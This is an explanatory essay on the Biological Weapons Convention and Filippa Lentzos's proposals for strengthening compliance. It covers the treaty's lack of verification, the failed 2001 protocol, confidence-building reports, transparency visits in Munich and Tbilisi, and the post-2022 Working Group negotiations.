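# Filippa Lentzos on the Biological Weapons Convention and how to strengthen compliance with it

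## What the Biological Weapons Convention bans and why it has no inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a 1972 treaty, bans developing, producing, acquiring, transferring and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. It entered into force in March 1975 and now has 189 member countries. Unlike the main treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, it has no inspectorate and no agreed procedure for checking whether its members comply. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, has spent much of her career studying how a country can show the others that it is complying, and what they can do if they doubt it.

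Lentzos trained in human sciences and took a doctorate in sociology; the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes her as a biologist and social scientist. She worked at the London School of Economics for ten years before moving to King's College London in 2012. Her current King's College London profile, *Filippa Lentzos*, lists her as Reader (associate professor) in Science and International Security in the Department of War Studies and as an Associate Senior Researcher at SIPRI. She also chairs a World Health Organization advisory group on the responsible use of the life sciences. Her most relevant role for the treaty is NGO Coordinator, which she has held since at least 2019 and which involves coordinating the non-governmental organisations that follow the treaty. A former British disarmament ambassador, quoted in King's College London (2022), credited her with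 an ability to "translate" between experts and diplomats.

### A ban that turns on purpose

Article I of the treaty bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which include protection and disease prevention. It does not list forbidden microbes. The international lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, in a 2021 introductory note to the treaty on the United Nations' legal website, calls this a test of type, quantity and purpose, though it is more commonly known as the general purpose criterion. Its great advantage, as Barry de Vries explains in the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026), is that the ban covers agents and techniques that did not exist when diplomats wrote it. A second clause bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems for the hostile use of such agents.

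The BWC's text does not expressly ban the use of biological weapons, which the 1925 Geneva Protocol had already prohibited in war. States parties have agreed since 1996 that using them also breaches the BWC.

The drawback of a purpose test is that the same microbe can be lawful or unlawful, depending on what its owner intends to do with it. Specialists call the materials, equipment and knowledge involved "dual use" because they can be used for both peaceful and hostile purposes.

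An observer outside an army's high-containment laboratory cannot tell whether the staff are preparing a weapon or doing biodefence, the permitted work of protecting people against biological attack. The observer sees only a fence, guards and a large ventilation plant. Even learning that the staff grow a dangerous pathogen and study how it causes disease would not settle the question, because both vaccine development and weapons work can involve this. A stock far larger than any vaccine project needs would call for an explanation, but a small weapons programme need never hold one. The difference lies in the purpose of the work, and the evidence for that is in plans, budgets, laboratory records and the answers people give to questions.

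The treaty leaves this grey area wide. Britain's first draft, in 1969, would have banned research aimed at producing biological weapons, but the final text's prohibitions start at development. In *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Lentzos warned that biodefence programmes were growing in number, size and scope, and that states disagreed most sharply about the activities closest to what the treaty bans. She returned to the subject in a 2026 interview, and the summary in CNS's *When biology becomes a threat to us all* (2026) describes the boundary between biodefence and offensive research as "quietly shifting".

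### Why inspectors cannot count microbes

Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on material accountancy. They compare a plant's records of the uranium or plutonium that came in, went out and stayed on site with their own measurements. An unexplained gap may mean that someone has diverted material. Chemical inspectors can do something similar with the chemicals that states declare. The method works because the material is hard to make and does not multiply.

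Counting stocks of biological agents would not reliably show whether a government is complying, because living organisms multiply and most of them also exist in nature. A government could destroy its entire declared stock in front of witnesses, keep one vial, and grow the rest back later without creating a discrepancy in its records. A discrepancy would also be weak evidence of a violation, because cultures grow and die during ordinary work. Counting equipment would not solve the problem. As Lentzos points out, the relevant tools and skills are spread across many scientific disciplines and industries, nearly all of them engaged in legitimate business. She quotes a 2019 British working paper which held that compliance with the BWC is a matter of "transparency, insight and candour".

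Inspections can still be useful, because an inspector can check whether a site's staff, equipment and records fit its declared purpose. But the result is a judgement, which a government can dispute much more easily than a missing kilogram of plutonium.

### How the treaty came to lack verification

In arms control, verification means agreed procedures for gathering and judging evidence of whether states comply. The BWC's drafters deliberately left it out.

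After the Second World War, disarmament talks dealt with biological and chemical weapons together and made little progress. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, a step that UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, credits with helping to break the impasse. Fred Mulley, the British minister who presented the proposal in Geneva, said that "no verification is possible" in the usual disarmament sense, and that a fully effective system was "beyond the wit of man to devise". His government believed that weaker arrangements could still reduce the risk of joining to a level states would accept.

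Britain tabled a full draft on 10 July 1969, which is reproduced in *July 2019 selections* (2019) by the documentary project CBW Events. Under the draft, a state that believed it had suffered a biological attack could complain to the United Nations Secretary-General, who would investigate and report to the Security Council. In a companion resolution, the Council would have asked the Secretary-General to prepare for such inquiries in advance. Complaints about the production or possession of weapons would go to the Council, and the Secretary-General would investigate them only if the Council asked. The draft therefore offered independent fact-finding only for alleged use, and a permanent member of the Council could have blocked an inquiry into its own hidden production programme.

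The two superpowers then weakened it. The Soviet Union submitted its own draft in March 1971, and on 5 August the American and Soviet delegations submitted identical texts that left out the Secretary-General's investigations and the express ban on use. Five days later the British ambassador, Henry Hainworth, told the conference that the new drafts had "a less ambitious objective", according to CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology*, but Britain accepted them. That November, a member of parliament asked whether the government would try to restore automatic fact-finding. The minister replied that the text was "the best available compromise in the circumstances" and that reopening it could put the treaty at risk, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 19 November 1971 vol 826 cc232-3W* (1971).

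France refused to sign and did not join until 1984. Its representative told the United Nations that the treaty pointed towards "disarmament without control". He also objected that making each state rely on its own means of observation discriminates against states that have few.

What survived of the British scheme was a set of what the scholar Nicholas Sims calls "functional substitutes" for verification, in four articles:

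- Article IV obliges each state to take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control.
- Article V obliges states to consult one another and to cooperate in solving problems that arise under the treaty.
- Article VI allows a state that finds another in breach to complain to the Security Council, with its evidence, and obliges all parties to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.
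- Article VII obliges states to assist a party that asks for help, if the Council decides that a violation has exposed that party to danger.

Articles VI and VII both depend on the Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold a veto. Any of the five can block an investigation of itself or an ally, as well as the finding that would trigger help for a victim. No other body can act in the Council's place, because under the United Nations Charter only the Council can enforce anything against a state.

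This weakness showed in 1979, when anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Moscow blamed infected meat, while Washington and London alleged an accidental release from a weapons facility. No country took the case to the Security Council, and Lentzos thinks this was probably because the Soviet Union could have vetoed any inquiry. Russia did not acknowledge Soviet violations of the treaty until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The violations had run from 1975, when the treaty took effect, to 1991, even though the Soviet Union was one of its three official depositaries. Britain, the United States and Russia then agreed on reciprocal site visits, but these stopped after three rounds without settling whether Russia was complying.

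The veto protects states that violate the convention, and the same procedure also does little to help states that are falsely accused. De Vries cites Russia's false allegations about laboratories in Ukraine, which brought Article VI to prominence. Such accusations lead to no independent fact-finding, so no neutral body can clear the accused state.

Consultation under Article V has a somewhat better record. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest over Cuban territory, and states parties held a formal meeting under a procedure they had worked out in 1980. Both governments were satisfied with how the meeting handled the matter, although states parties did not reach a verdict there on whether the accusation was true.

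### The attempt to add verification, 1991 to 2001

Suspicion of the Soviet Union and Iraq made verification the most contentious subject at the Third Review Conference in 1991. (States parties hold Review Conferences about every five years to assess the treaty and decide further steps by consensus.) Some governments wanted to start drafting a verification protocol at once, while others were less keen. They settled on a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible measures from a scientific and technical standpoint only.

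VEREX reported in September 1993 on 21 measures, some for use on site and some at a distance. The experts agreed that no measure could verify compliance by itself, though some could in combination. In their formal conclusion, they said more cautiously that the measures could be useful "to varying degrees" in raising confidence. They also recorded technical shortcomings, so both supporters and sceptics of verification could cite their findings. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) recalls both the shortcomings and the more hopeful findings.

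A special conference in September 1994 set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, to draft a legally binding instrument that might include "possible verification measures". States agreed on the group's mandate at the last minute, as a package deal. Several members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc made up largely of developing countries, got Article X, which concerns peaceful scientific cooperation, included in the mandate.

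The Ad Hoc Group met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. Governments that wanted a strong draft protocol took the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model. States would declare their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and other relevant sites. Inspectors would make routine, non-accusatory visits to declared sites to encourage accurate declarations. A state could also demand a short-notice investigation of any facility it suspected, declared or not, or a field investigation if it believed it had been attacked with biological weapons. Further provisions would protect confidential information and promote peaceful cooperation.

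Several governments ran practice visits to test these ideas. Similar trials had helped countries move closer to agreement in the chemical weapons talks, but these did not appear to persuade the states that opposed visits. The word "verification" was also contentious because the United States tied it to the standards of nuclear arms control, so some delegations used "compliance monitoring" instead. The draft grew to about 310 pages, with square brackets around disputed wording. Revill and his co-authors counted 1,222 opening brackets and 1,221 closing brackets in the last available version.

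In March 2001 the chair, Ambassador Tibor Tóth of Hungary, tried to break the deadlock with his own text, which gave his best guess at a compromise on each open issue. That June, Sims (2001), in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC*, judged that most of the 50-odd governments that regularly took part were broadly ready to conclude. But in May, China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka had jointly called for a return to the old bracketed draft.

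The United States rejected Tóth's text on 25 July 2001. Its delegation argued that the traditional arms control model did not suit biological weapons, and that the protocol would be ineffective and would undermine the American biodefence programme, the pharmaceutical industry and national export controls. Revill and colleagues add that American drug and biotechnology companies feared the theft of commercial secrets. They cite Nikita Smidovich, a veteran of the United Nations inspections in Iraq, who thought that chemical companies had accepted inspections partly out of "historical guilt" over their industry's involvement with chemical weapons, a history that biotechnology companies did not share.

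A protocol can be both too weak to catch cheats and too intrusive for everyone else. Declarations and routine visits fall mainly on states and companies that report honestly, while a government with a secret programme would not declare it. The drafters' answer was the short-notice investigation of undeclared sites. Its value again depends on the purpose test, since inspectors might visit a suspect laboratory and still be unable to say what the work was for.

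The July session ended in acrimony, without agreement even on a report of its own proceedings. Several states that had themselves resisted strong compliance measures blamed the United States alone. Lentzos's UNIDIR paper does not support them, and neither does the account by Revill and his co-authors, two of whom took part in the talks as Australian and New Zealand diplomats. They write that the American concerns did not surprise other delegations and that other major powers shared them to some extent. The American refusal did end the negotiation. Nobody can now establish whether the other opponents would have accepted Tóth's text without that refusal, and the disagreements bracketed in the negotiating text give little reason to think so.

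After the protocol failed, Articles IV to VII and the yearly reports that states parties had agreed in 1986 to exchange had to substitute for verification. Lentzos considers them unsuited to that purpose unless states regularly review and strengthen them. Verification did not return to the agenda until 2022. Her proposals start from the parts of the protocol that states could use without a new legal agreement.

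## Lentzos's case for strengthening compliance step by step

Lentzos argues that governments can gather enough evidence to judge reasonably whether other states are complying with the BWC, though she does not think anyone can prove compliance. In her view, governments should improve their means of assessing compliance one by one, without waiting for agreement on a complete verification system.

### From "Hard to Prove" to a layered account

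Lentzos used the title *Hard to Prove* for a 2011 journal article on the treaty's "verification quandary" and again for a 2013 policy brief. Presenting the brief, Lentzos (2013) called certainty about full compliance "exceptionally difficult" because the treaty leaves states to interpret the intent behind an activity. Governments were already submitting compliance reports, but they had no way of learning whether the information reassured anyone. Her main remedy at that stage was to hold regular forums in which states would comment on each other's reports and answer questions. Participation would be by invitation, and discussions would be conducted "constructively and amicably, not adversarially".

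Two years later, in *3D BIO*, Lentzos (2015) made a more demanding proposal. States with biodefence programmes or maximum-containment laboratories would take turns visiting each other's facilities and compare what they saw with what the host had declared. She limited the scheme to these states because cheaper and better technology had vastly increased the number of sites that could in some sense produce a biological weapon, and no visiting programme could cover them all. Biodefence sites are few, and they are where permitted work comes closest to prohibited work.

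By 2019 several governments had tried out visits and reviews of their own, and Lentzos had taken part in two of them. Her 2019 paper for UNIDIR no longer relies on a special group of states. Building on an idea of Nicholas Sims, she sorts the arrangements that already exist into three layers:

- The legally binding layer consists of Articles IV to VII, the treaty's own substitutes for verification.
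- The politically binding layer consists of the confidence-building measures (CBMs), the yearly reports that states parties agreed by consensus to exchange.
- The voluntary layer consists of whatever else individual states choose to do, such as inviting foreign experts into a laboratory.

Verification would be a fourth layer, but it is missing, so each government judges the others with its own resources. Lentzos thinks a collective judgement would be better, if states ever came to accept one. In her 2020 article in the *Nonproliferation Review*, she keeps the same three layers and describes the aim as managing "perceptions of the intent behind dual-use capacities", a more modest goal than detecting violations.

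### Consultation without a verdict

Lentzos regards Article V, the duty to consult, as the most important of the four articles in the first layer, but it contains no procedure. At the First Review Conference in 1980, Sweden proposed a consultative committee that would establish the facts before a dispute reached the Security Council, where permanent members have a veto. Sweden secured only part of its proposal: any state party gained the right to call a meeting of experts open to all members.

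Cuba was the first to use that right, in its 1997 complaint against the United States over an insect pest that had ravaged potatoes in Matanzas province. According to the UNIDIR paper, delegations widely considered that the meeting met the obligation to consult, although it did not resolve the accusation.

The case showed that a small country could bring a complaint against a superpower and have it answered in front of the other members. But the meeting had no investigators, so governments learned little about whether the infestation was natural. No other state called such a meeting until Russia did in 2022. Governments can also consult in private, though Lentzos expects they rarely do so over serious suspicions. Britain told her in 2019 that it had not started any such consultation since the visits to Russian sites in the 1990s.

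### The yearly reports

States parties introduced CBMs in 1986 as a stopgap, at a time when many of them expected a verification system to follow. A complete return now has six forms. They cover:

- research centres, laboratories and biodefence programmes
- outbreaks of disease
- publication of research results
- laws and regulations
- past offensive or defensive programmes
- vaccine production facilities

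Reports for the previous calendar year are due on 15 April.

For three decades, until 2021, no more than half of the members submitted a report in any year. The number of reports has since risen to a record 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 states parties had reported for that year's round, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's four-person secretariat, which expected a new record. The unit's head, Daniel Feakes, said in a briefing that August, transcribed by the United Nations (2025), that the number of states that had never reported had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35, and that 63 states had reported in every one of the past six years.

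The number of public reports has grown much less. Thirty states made their reports public in 2016, and 18 of those reports included information on biodefence. In August 2025, about 36 of the 102 reports received by then (35 per cent) were public. Other governments can read the restricted reports, but independent researchers cannot.

Few governments seem to read each other's reports. At a workshop in late 2024, the secretariat polled about 60 of the officials who handle treaty business in their capitals. Only 7 per cent said they regularly looked at other countries' reports, and 29 per cent said they never did. The sample was not representative, as Feakes acknowledged, but these are the people most likely to read the reports. In the same poll, 77 per cent saw value in discussing the reports collectively, which Lentzos had proposed in 2013.

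Experts also disagree about what the reports are for. Lentzos treats them as evidence for judging compliance, because complete returns over many years let other states see what normal activity in a country looks like. Feakes told delegates that the measures are no substitute for verification and were not designed to assess compliance. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University are more critical, concluding in *BWC confidence building measures* that the reports have made no meaningful difference to confidence in compliance. They cite low participation and doubts about whether submissions are complete and accurate. Participation has risen recently, but this does not resolve the doubts about completeness and accuracy. States have barely changed the forms since 1991, and according to CBW Events (2026), delegates were still negotiating a paragraph on possible improvements.

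### Visits to Munich and Tbilisi

Visits are one way to check a report against the place it describes, but voluntary measures began with less intrusive exercises. Canada published a detailed account of how it enforces the treaty at home and invited others to do the same. France held the first "peer review" in 2013, when experts from nine countries, including China and India, heard presentations on French controls and visited two civilian laboratories. The Benelux countries reviewed one another in 2015. Morocco held a review in 2017 that included visits to five institutions, according to UNIDIR's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024).

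Germany went further in August 2016 by opening a military site, the Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology in Munich, to visitors. It invited all states parties and hosted 20 government representatives from Europe, Africa, Asia, the Middle East and the United States. No name badge listed Russia or China. Lentzos (2016), the only civil society observer, describes the exercise in *Increasing Transparency in Biodefence*.

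The visitors had Germany's latest CBM report, which gave the institute's floor area, its 65 staff and its recent publications. Twelve of them, with Lentzos, toured all of a building's roughly 60 rooms except a few sealed for asbestos removal. Two experts entered the high-containment laboratory while others watched through a window and on a monitor. The visitors could question staff, look at laboratory notebooks and ask for documents. They saw the forms the institute uses to assess dual-use research but never received a safety incident report they had requested. They assumed the institute had overlooked the request or run out of time.

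The experts then had an hour alone to agree on an assessment. One pointed out that somebody could misuse the types of pathogen held there. Others replied that they had seen no sign of work on a weapon or a means of delivering one. The discussion leader said she would avoid the words "full compliance" because the group had not seen everything. In their statement, the experts instead spoke of "reassurance" that the institute's activities were within the purposes the treaty permits. Lentzos summarizes their assessment somewhat more strongly, writing that they judged the institute compliant "with a high degree of confidence".

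She also criticised the format. The organisers had borrowed their rules from chemical weapons inspections, so the visiting experts could conduct formal interviews, have photographs taken and check geographical coordinates. None of them did, because it felt out of place for invited guests. They also had not met beforehand to divide up the work. Lentzos concluded that future visitors should spend less time on equipment and more on talking to staff about how they work and how the institute oversees them.

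The November 2018 visit to the Richard Lugar Center for Public Health Research in Tbilisi was a harder test because Russia had already accused the laboratory of weapons work. Lentzos considered the accusations unfounded. The centre is a civilian Georgian facility with a small United States Army research unit as a tenant, and Russia had been questioning the American presence there in increasingly hostile terms.

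*Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia* (Lentzos 2018) reports that 19 representatives of 17 countries took part in the visit. Lentzos and one official each from the European Union's diplomatic service and the treaty secretariat joined them. Again, no one came from Russia or China. The group saw the laboratories, warehouses, incinerator, vaccine store and roof, as well as the American unit's laboratory and offices. Four members spent three hours in the high-containment laboratory. By the end, the visitors were confident that they had been able to access every part of the site.

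They reported that they had "observed nothing that was inconsistent with" peaceful purposes. They spent nearly three hours settling the wording of the 11-paragraph statement because they knew how governments would use it. Georgia had said in advance that it was not asking for a formal judgement on compliance, but its deputy foreign minister told the press on the first morning that the visit was a "tool to counter false media propaganda".

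Georgia and Germany presented the findings to the other states parties in a 2018 working paper, *Building Confidence through Transparency*. It had nine co-sponsors, including Iraq, Malaysia, Mali, Britain and the United States. Russia, China, the United States, Britain and Sweden commented in the discussion that followed in Geneva. One complaint was that such visits had no robust methodology and so left room for politically motivated conclusions. Delegates also disagreed about whether visitors should take samples.

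Lentzos had drawn nearly the opposite lesson. She wanted to drop the written questions, formal interviews and photographs because they made an invited visit look like an inspection. Governments are probably more willing to host informal visits, but a hostile government can also dismiss the results more easily, and the Lugar Center most needed to persuade sceptics.

### Building the protocol from its parts

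In the longer term, Lentzos plans to recover what she can from the draft protocol that collapsed in 2001. She follows Richard Lennane, who argued in 2011 that parts of the protocol could still be used even though the package as a whole had failed. Four parts of the draft bear on verification, and she matches each to something states already do.

| Part of the draft protocol | Closest existing arrangement | Work still needed |
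|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Meetings under Article V | Clearer procedures |
| Declarations | CBMs | Better forms, fuller participation |
| Investigations | Secretary-General's Mechanism | Readiness to investigate a biological attack |
| Visits | Peer reviews and transparency visits | More hosts and more experience |

States would try each part on a small scale, correct what did not work and bring in more participants. Once governments knew from experience what the measures involved, they could combine them in a legally binding instrument. In her 2015 paper, Lentzos also gave a political reason for this order. The European Union could support the steps as progress towards verification, the United States could support them without endorsing verification, and advocates of a binding treaty could accept them as preparation.

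The Secretary-General's Mechanism is the most developed of the four arrangements, though it is outside the BWC. The General Assembly established it in 1987, after reports of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq War. Any United Nations member can report an alleged chemical or biological attack. The Secretary-General then decides whether to investigate, so no permanent member of the Security Council can veto the inquiry. The Secretary-General chooses a team from a list of experts nominated by governments, and the team should leave within 48 hours of the decision. Team members interview witnesses and collect samples, and at least two laboratories analyse identical sets of these samples. The Secretary-General sends the findings to all member states.

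The United Nations has used the mechanism three times, always to investigate alleged chemical attacks. An inquiry in Mozambique in 1992 was inconclusive, and one in Azerbaijan the same year found no evidence of chemical weapons. In Syria in 2013, investigators concluded that chemical weapons had been used in four of the seven incidents they examined.

The mechanism's readiness for a biological case depends on exercises. *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* (Brackmann, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a ten-day exercise in Berlin in 2022, in which 19 experts from 16 countries investigated a fictional outbreak among refugees. Lentzos and her nine co-authors all helped to organise or evaluate the exercise. They consider the mechanism operationally ready, but they found weaknesses in planning, sampling and interviewing. Organisers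 have since added training courses.

In 2013 Lentzos listed access and the host country's cooperation among the mechanism's recurrent problems. The Berlin exercise included difficult border crossings and negotiations with officials, but it could not test what would happen if a government refused to let the team in, because in the scenario the affected country had asked for the investigation.

The larger gap is that the mechanism covers only alleged use. The draft protocol would also have allowed short-notice investigations of suspect facilities, the measure its drafters had aimed most directly at cheats. Lentzos offers no existing substitute for these investigations. A state that suspects a hidden production site can still only consult or go to the Security Council.

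### Honest states and hidden programmes

Every laboratory in these exercises accepted visitors voluntarily. A government with a secret weapons programme could refuse a visit or host one at a different site, and it could leave the programme out of its CBM report. Lentzos concedes in the UNIDIR paper that voluntary measures are "limited as tools for the verification of compliance" and may not build confidence among all states or in every situation.

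Inspections in unwilling countries have had mixed results. In 2015 Lentzos pointed to the United Nations inspections in Iraq, which showed that inspectors on site can tell weapons work from peaceful biology. The Security Council had imposed those inspections on a country that had just lost a war. The American and British visits to Russian sites in the 1990s had no such mandate, and they failed because access was difficult.

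Her case is stronger for states that have nothing to hide. If a government wrongly believes that a rival's biodefence programme conceals a weapon, it may use that belief to justify its own weapons programme. Openness could prevent this even if it never exposed a violator, but there is little evidence that it has this effect. Lentzos reports that the visits raised the participants' confidence, but their governments had chosen to send them. The Lugar visit did not end Russian accusations against American-backed laboratories, and in 2022 Russia took its accusations about sites in Ukraine to the Security Council. The visit may have done more to reassure governments that had not taken a side.

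Even full access cannot establish a state's intent, and Lentzos writes that biodefence work could turn from legal to illegal "literally overnight". She argues that the judgement need not rest on a single report or visit, because several sources together "may give a reasonable indication" of intent over time, as she put it after Munich. A report that departs from a country's usual pattern gives others a reason to ask questions, and a visit lets them compare the answers with what they see. The resulting judgement could still be wrong, but it would be based on more than suspicion or a government's word.

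It is less clear how voluntary practice would become a binding treaty. Lentzos expects familiarity to make governments more willing to accept obligations, yet the practice visits of the 1990s did not persuade the states that opposed visits. She also accepts that a stronger regime must satisfy the whole membership, including the many developing countries that want more peaceful cooperation under Article X. States can test consultation, reporting and visits separately, but they would have to negotiate the whole package again to make them binding.

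## Rival plans for a stronger treaty and the negotiations since 2022

In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological activities, which both governments denied. Russia used both of the treaty's procedures for suspected violations, consultation under Article V and a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. No state had invoked Article VI before, so the case tested whether the treaty could settle a serious accusation between hostile powers.

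### Russia's accusations and the Security Council vote

States parties held the consultative meeting in September 2022. Lentzos described what followed in *Biological Weapons Convention* (2023), an article she wrote with Tancredi Francese, an Italian diplomat who helped to run the 2022 Review Conference. In October 2022, Russia told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that its questions had not received "exhaustive answers". It presented itself as a member exercising its rights and said it might use "the entire toolbox envisaged by the Convention". The following spring, a Russian parliamentary commission concluded that the United States had been carrying out plans since 1991 to exploit post-Soviet countries for military biological purposes. China gave Russia some support. In March 2023, Presidents Putin and Xi expressed "serious concern" about American military biological activities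 at home and abroad.

Lentzos (2022) rejected the accusations in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, which a colleague read to the same committee on 13 October. She wrote that the laboratories were public health facilities supported through the treaty's own cooperation programmes, and that the claims about them were "nothing but lies". She feared that the claims would erode trust in disease control and discourage aid for peaceful research. She also criticised the states that had kept out of the dispute. Fewer than half of the eligible states had attended the September meeting, and a third of the participants had said nothing. This suggested to her that most members were "simply uninterested in the hard work" of keeping the world free of biological weapons. She urged governments to rebut baseless accusations quickly and in public.

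In late October Russia submitted a draft resolution asking the Security Council to set up a commission of inquiry. The timing surprised diplomats, because the Review Conference was only weeks away and Russia had done little of the usual groundwork. The draft also left out who would chair the commission, how it would gather information and why it had only a month to work. Russia and China voted in favour, France, Britain and the United States voted against, and the ten elected members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even without a veto. If it had won nine votes, the United States, one of the two accused states, could still have vetoed it.

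Lentzos and Francese list support for Russia, indecision and lack of interest as possible explanations for the ten abstentions, but they also suggest that the silence in the Council and at the September meeting may have been a coordinated protest against Moscow's manoeuvres. That is a kinder reading than the one in Lentzos's October statement. The governments did not explain their silence, so either reading could be right.

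Russia lost the vote but still influenced what other governments discussed. That autumn it had also proposed a General Assembly resolution on the Secretary-General's Mechanism, the United Nations procedure for investigating alleged use. The Assembly rejected it overwhelmingly, as it had rejected two earlier versions. Lentzos and Francese think the attempt mattered anyway, because delegations had to discuss verification in order to respond, and this drew attention to American reluctance on the subject. Lentzos considers Russia's campaign disinformation, but it helped revive discussion of verification, which she had long wanted governments to take up.

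### The bargain at the Ninth Review Conference

Delegates met at the Review Conference at the end of 2022 to assess how each article had worked over the past review period and to decide what to do next.

The article-by-article review broke down over Articles V and VI. Russia insisted on wording that called for a consensual solution to its allegations. The United States and Ukraine would accept only a note that the consultative meeting and the vote had taken place, because anything stronger might help Russia continue the argument. Neither side compromised, and delegates deleted the entire review from the final document. States parties therefore have no agreed assessment of the first use of Article VI.

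Losing the review could have made the rest of the document fail too. The Italian presidency kept the other negotiations going through informal consultations. There, some governments proposed reviving the Ad Hoc Group, which had negotiated the failed protocol in the 1990s. Others preferred a small group of government experts, a group on verification alone, or a working group open to everyone that would run for the whole five-year cycle.

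The compromise was an open working group with a very broad mandate. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces the mandate, which tells the group to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures" on seven subjects:

- international cooperation and assistance
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
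- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance and preparedness in case of an attack
- organisation and finance

The conference also decided in principle to create two permanent mechanisms, one to advise on science and technology and one to support peaceful cooperation under Article X. It left the working group to design both.

Each camp gained something from this package. Many developing countries got a mechanism for cooperation, and governments that wanted verification saw it return to the agenda after two decades. The word "possible" let opponents of a binding agreement accept the mandate. Another clause left the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate untouched, so states that still want to resume the old negotiation conceded nothing. Francese led the talks on this part of the outcome, and he and Lentzos naturally present it as an achievement. Reaching any agreement during the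 war in Ukraine was an achievement, but delegates did so largely by postponing their disagreements. The group also had to work by consensus, so any member could block its report.

### Three plans for the treaty

The group had 60 working days between 2023 and 2026 and set aside ten of them for compliance and verification, more than for any other subject. But by late 2024 it had spent more time on cooperation and on science than on compliance and verification. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, Littlewood and Lentzos (2024) reviewed the group's progress at the halfway point and classed governments' approaches as traditional, pragmatic or incremental. Jez Littlewood is also a specialist on the treaty.

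China, Iran and Russia are the main advocates of the traditional approach, a single legally binding agreement much like the protocol that collapsed in 2001. Iran cares most about technology transfer and hopes to restrict sanctions. China would start by reviewing what negotiators achieved in the 1990s. Russia has revived its old proposals for agreed definitions, lists of pathogens and equipment, and numerical tests of compliance.

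The best argument for a single agreement is that all members would accept the same duties, and no government could open its laboratories one year and close them the next. A government under suspicion would also be judged by rules it had accepted, which matters to states that distrust Western intelligence or Western visitors. But a single agreement needs everyone's consent at once, and the United States withheld its consent in 2001.

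The pragmatic approach has more varied support. Its backers want to find measures that would work before deciding their legal form, although many would eventually like a binding agreement. They have also worked across the regional blocs that used to obstruct consensus. Denmark, Malawi, Montenegro, Norway, Panama, Singapore and Uruguay, among others, wrote a joint paper on what any discussion of verification should consider. France and India proposed a database of the help that states could offer after an attack. Delegates had not discussed verification in the treaty's meetings for over 20 years, so few could know in advance which measures they would find acceptable. That is a strong reason to keep an open mind, but it does not settle a dispute between governments that have already decided their positions.

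Littlewood and Lentzos find it easier to define the incremental approach by what its supporters oppose, which is the idea that only a single binding instrument can strengthen the treaty. Its main supporters, the United States, Britain and the European Union, prefer to improve existing arrangements inside or outside the treaty. They can point to the work of the Global Partnership, a group of more than 20 donor states that has launched over 311 projects worth more than $1.6 billion since 2016.

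These governments were open to some binding measures. The United States suggested making some of the CBMs compulsory declarations, and the European Union could imagine special inspections closely linked to the Secretary-General's Mechanism. In a November 2024 paper, the United States and six other countries, including Australia, Germany and Britain, outlined an organisation that would help states implement the treaty and make "familiarization visits" to maximum-containment laboratories. Littlewood and Lentzos considered the paper more concrete than any other government proposal in over two decades. A familiarisation visit is still much weaker than an inspection, and critics can fairly ask whether a series of small improvements would ever produce a way to investigate a hidden programme.

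### Where the plans conflict

The oldest dispute is over whether measures must be legally binding. In February 2026, when delegates discussed the wording "possible legally-binding measures", some objected that no effective verification system is voluntary. Others replied that a binding core could have non-binding additions, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Both positions allow for a binding core, so they are closer than they seem. The harder problem is that some governments may refuse any binding measure. Littlewood and Lentzos warned in 2024 that the Working Group would probably fail if a few states insisted on one binding instrument or a few others ruled out all binding measures.

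Governments also disagree about what a verification system should cover. In February 2026, the United States proposed limiting it to Article I, which contains the main prohibitions, and Article II, which requires states to destroy existing weapons or convert them to peaceful use. Many delegations objected. Some pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions. Others wanted to include Article X, so that rich countries could also have to show that they were sharing technology. Lentzos and Francese had predicted in 2023 that consensus would be extremely difficult if Russia, China and others tied compliance to a protocol covering every provision of the treaty.

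Russia's numerical tests would give inspectors a declared limit on stocks to measure against, and Article I itself refers to "quantities". Most Western governments reject the idea because the ban depends on what the stocks are for. Littlewood and Lentzos agree, writing that material accountancy "will not work in the BWC". A count could still give inspectors reason to question a state, but it could not show that the state was complying.

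In August 2026 a Dutch diplomat found wording that both sides could accept. Future talks on verification would cover prohibited activities, agents and toxins "including quantities", and equipment and means of delivery, according to the United Nations transcript. The wording follows the structure of Article I and lets Russia bring up numerical limits without committing anyone to accept them.

Littlewood and Lentzos trace these disputes to a broader conflict over whether states should be able to join some measures and stay out of others. Opting in would let willing states begin at once, without one government holding up the rest. But a state with something to hide could opt out, and its rivals might then ask why they should accept visits that it had refused. China, Iran and Russia hold that only procedures agreed by consensus can establish confidence in compliance.

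Governments divide differently over money. Informal papers circulated in mid-2024 proposed six more staff for the treaty's small secretariat and higher compulsory contributions from members. Littlewood and Lentzos criticized states that opposed any increase, arguing that if that was their position, "work may as well end now". The chair's draft of October 2025 proposed three new posts, which would bring the secretariat to seven.

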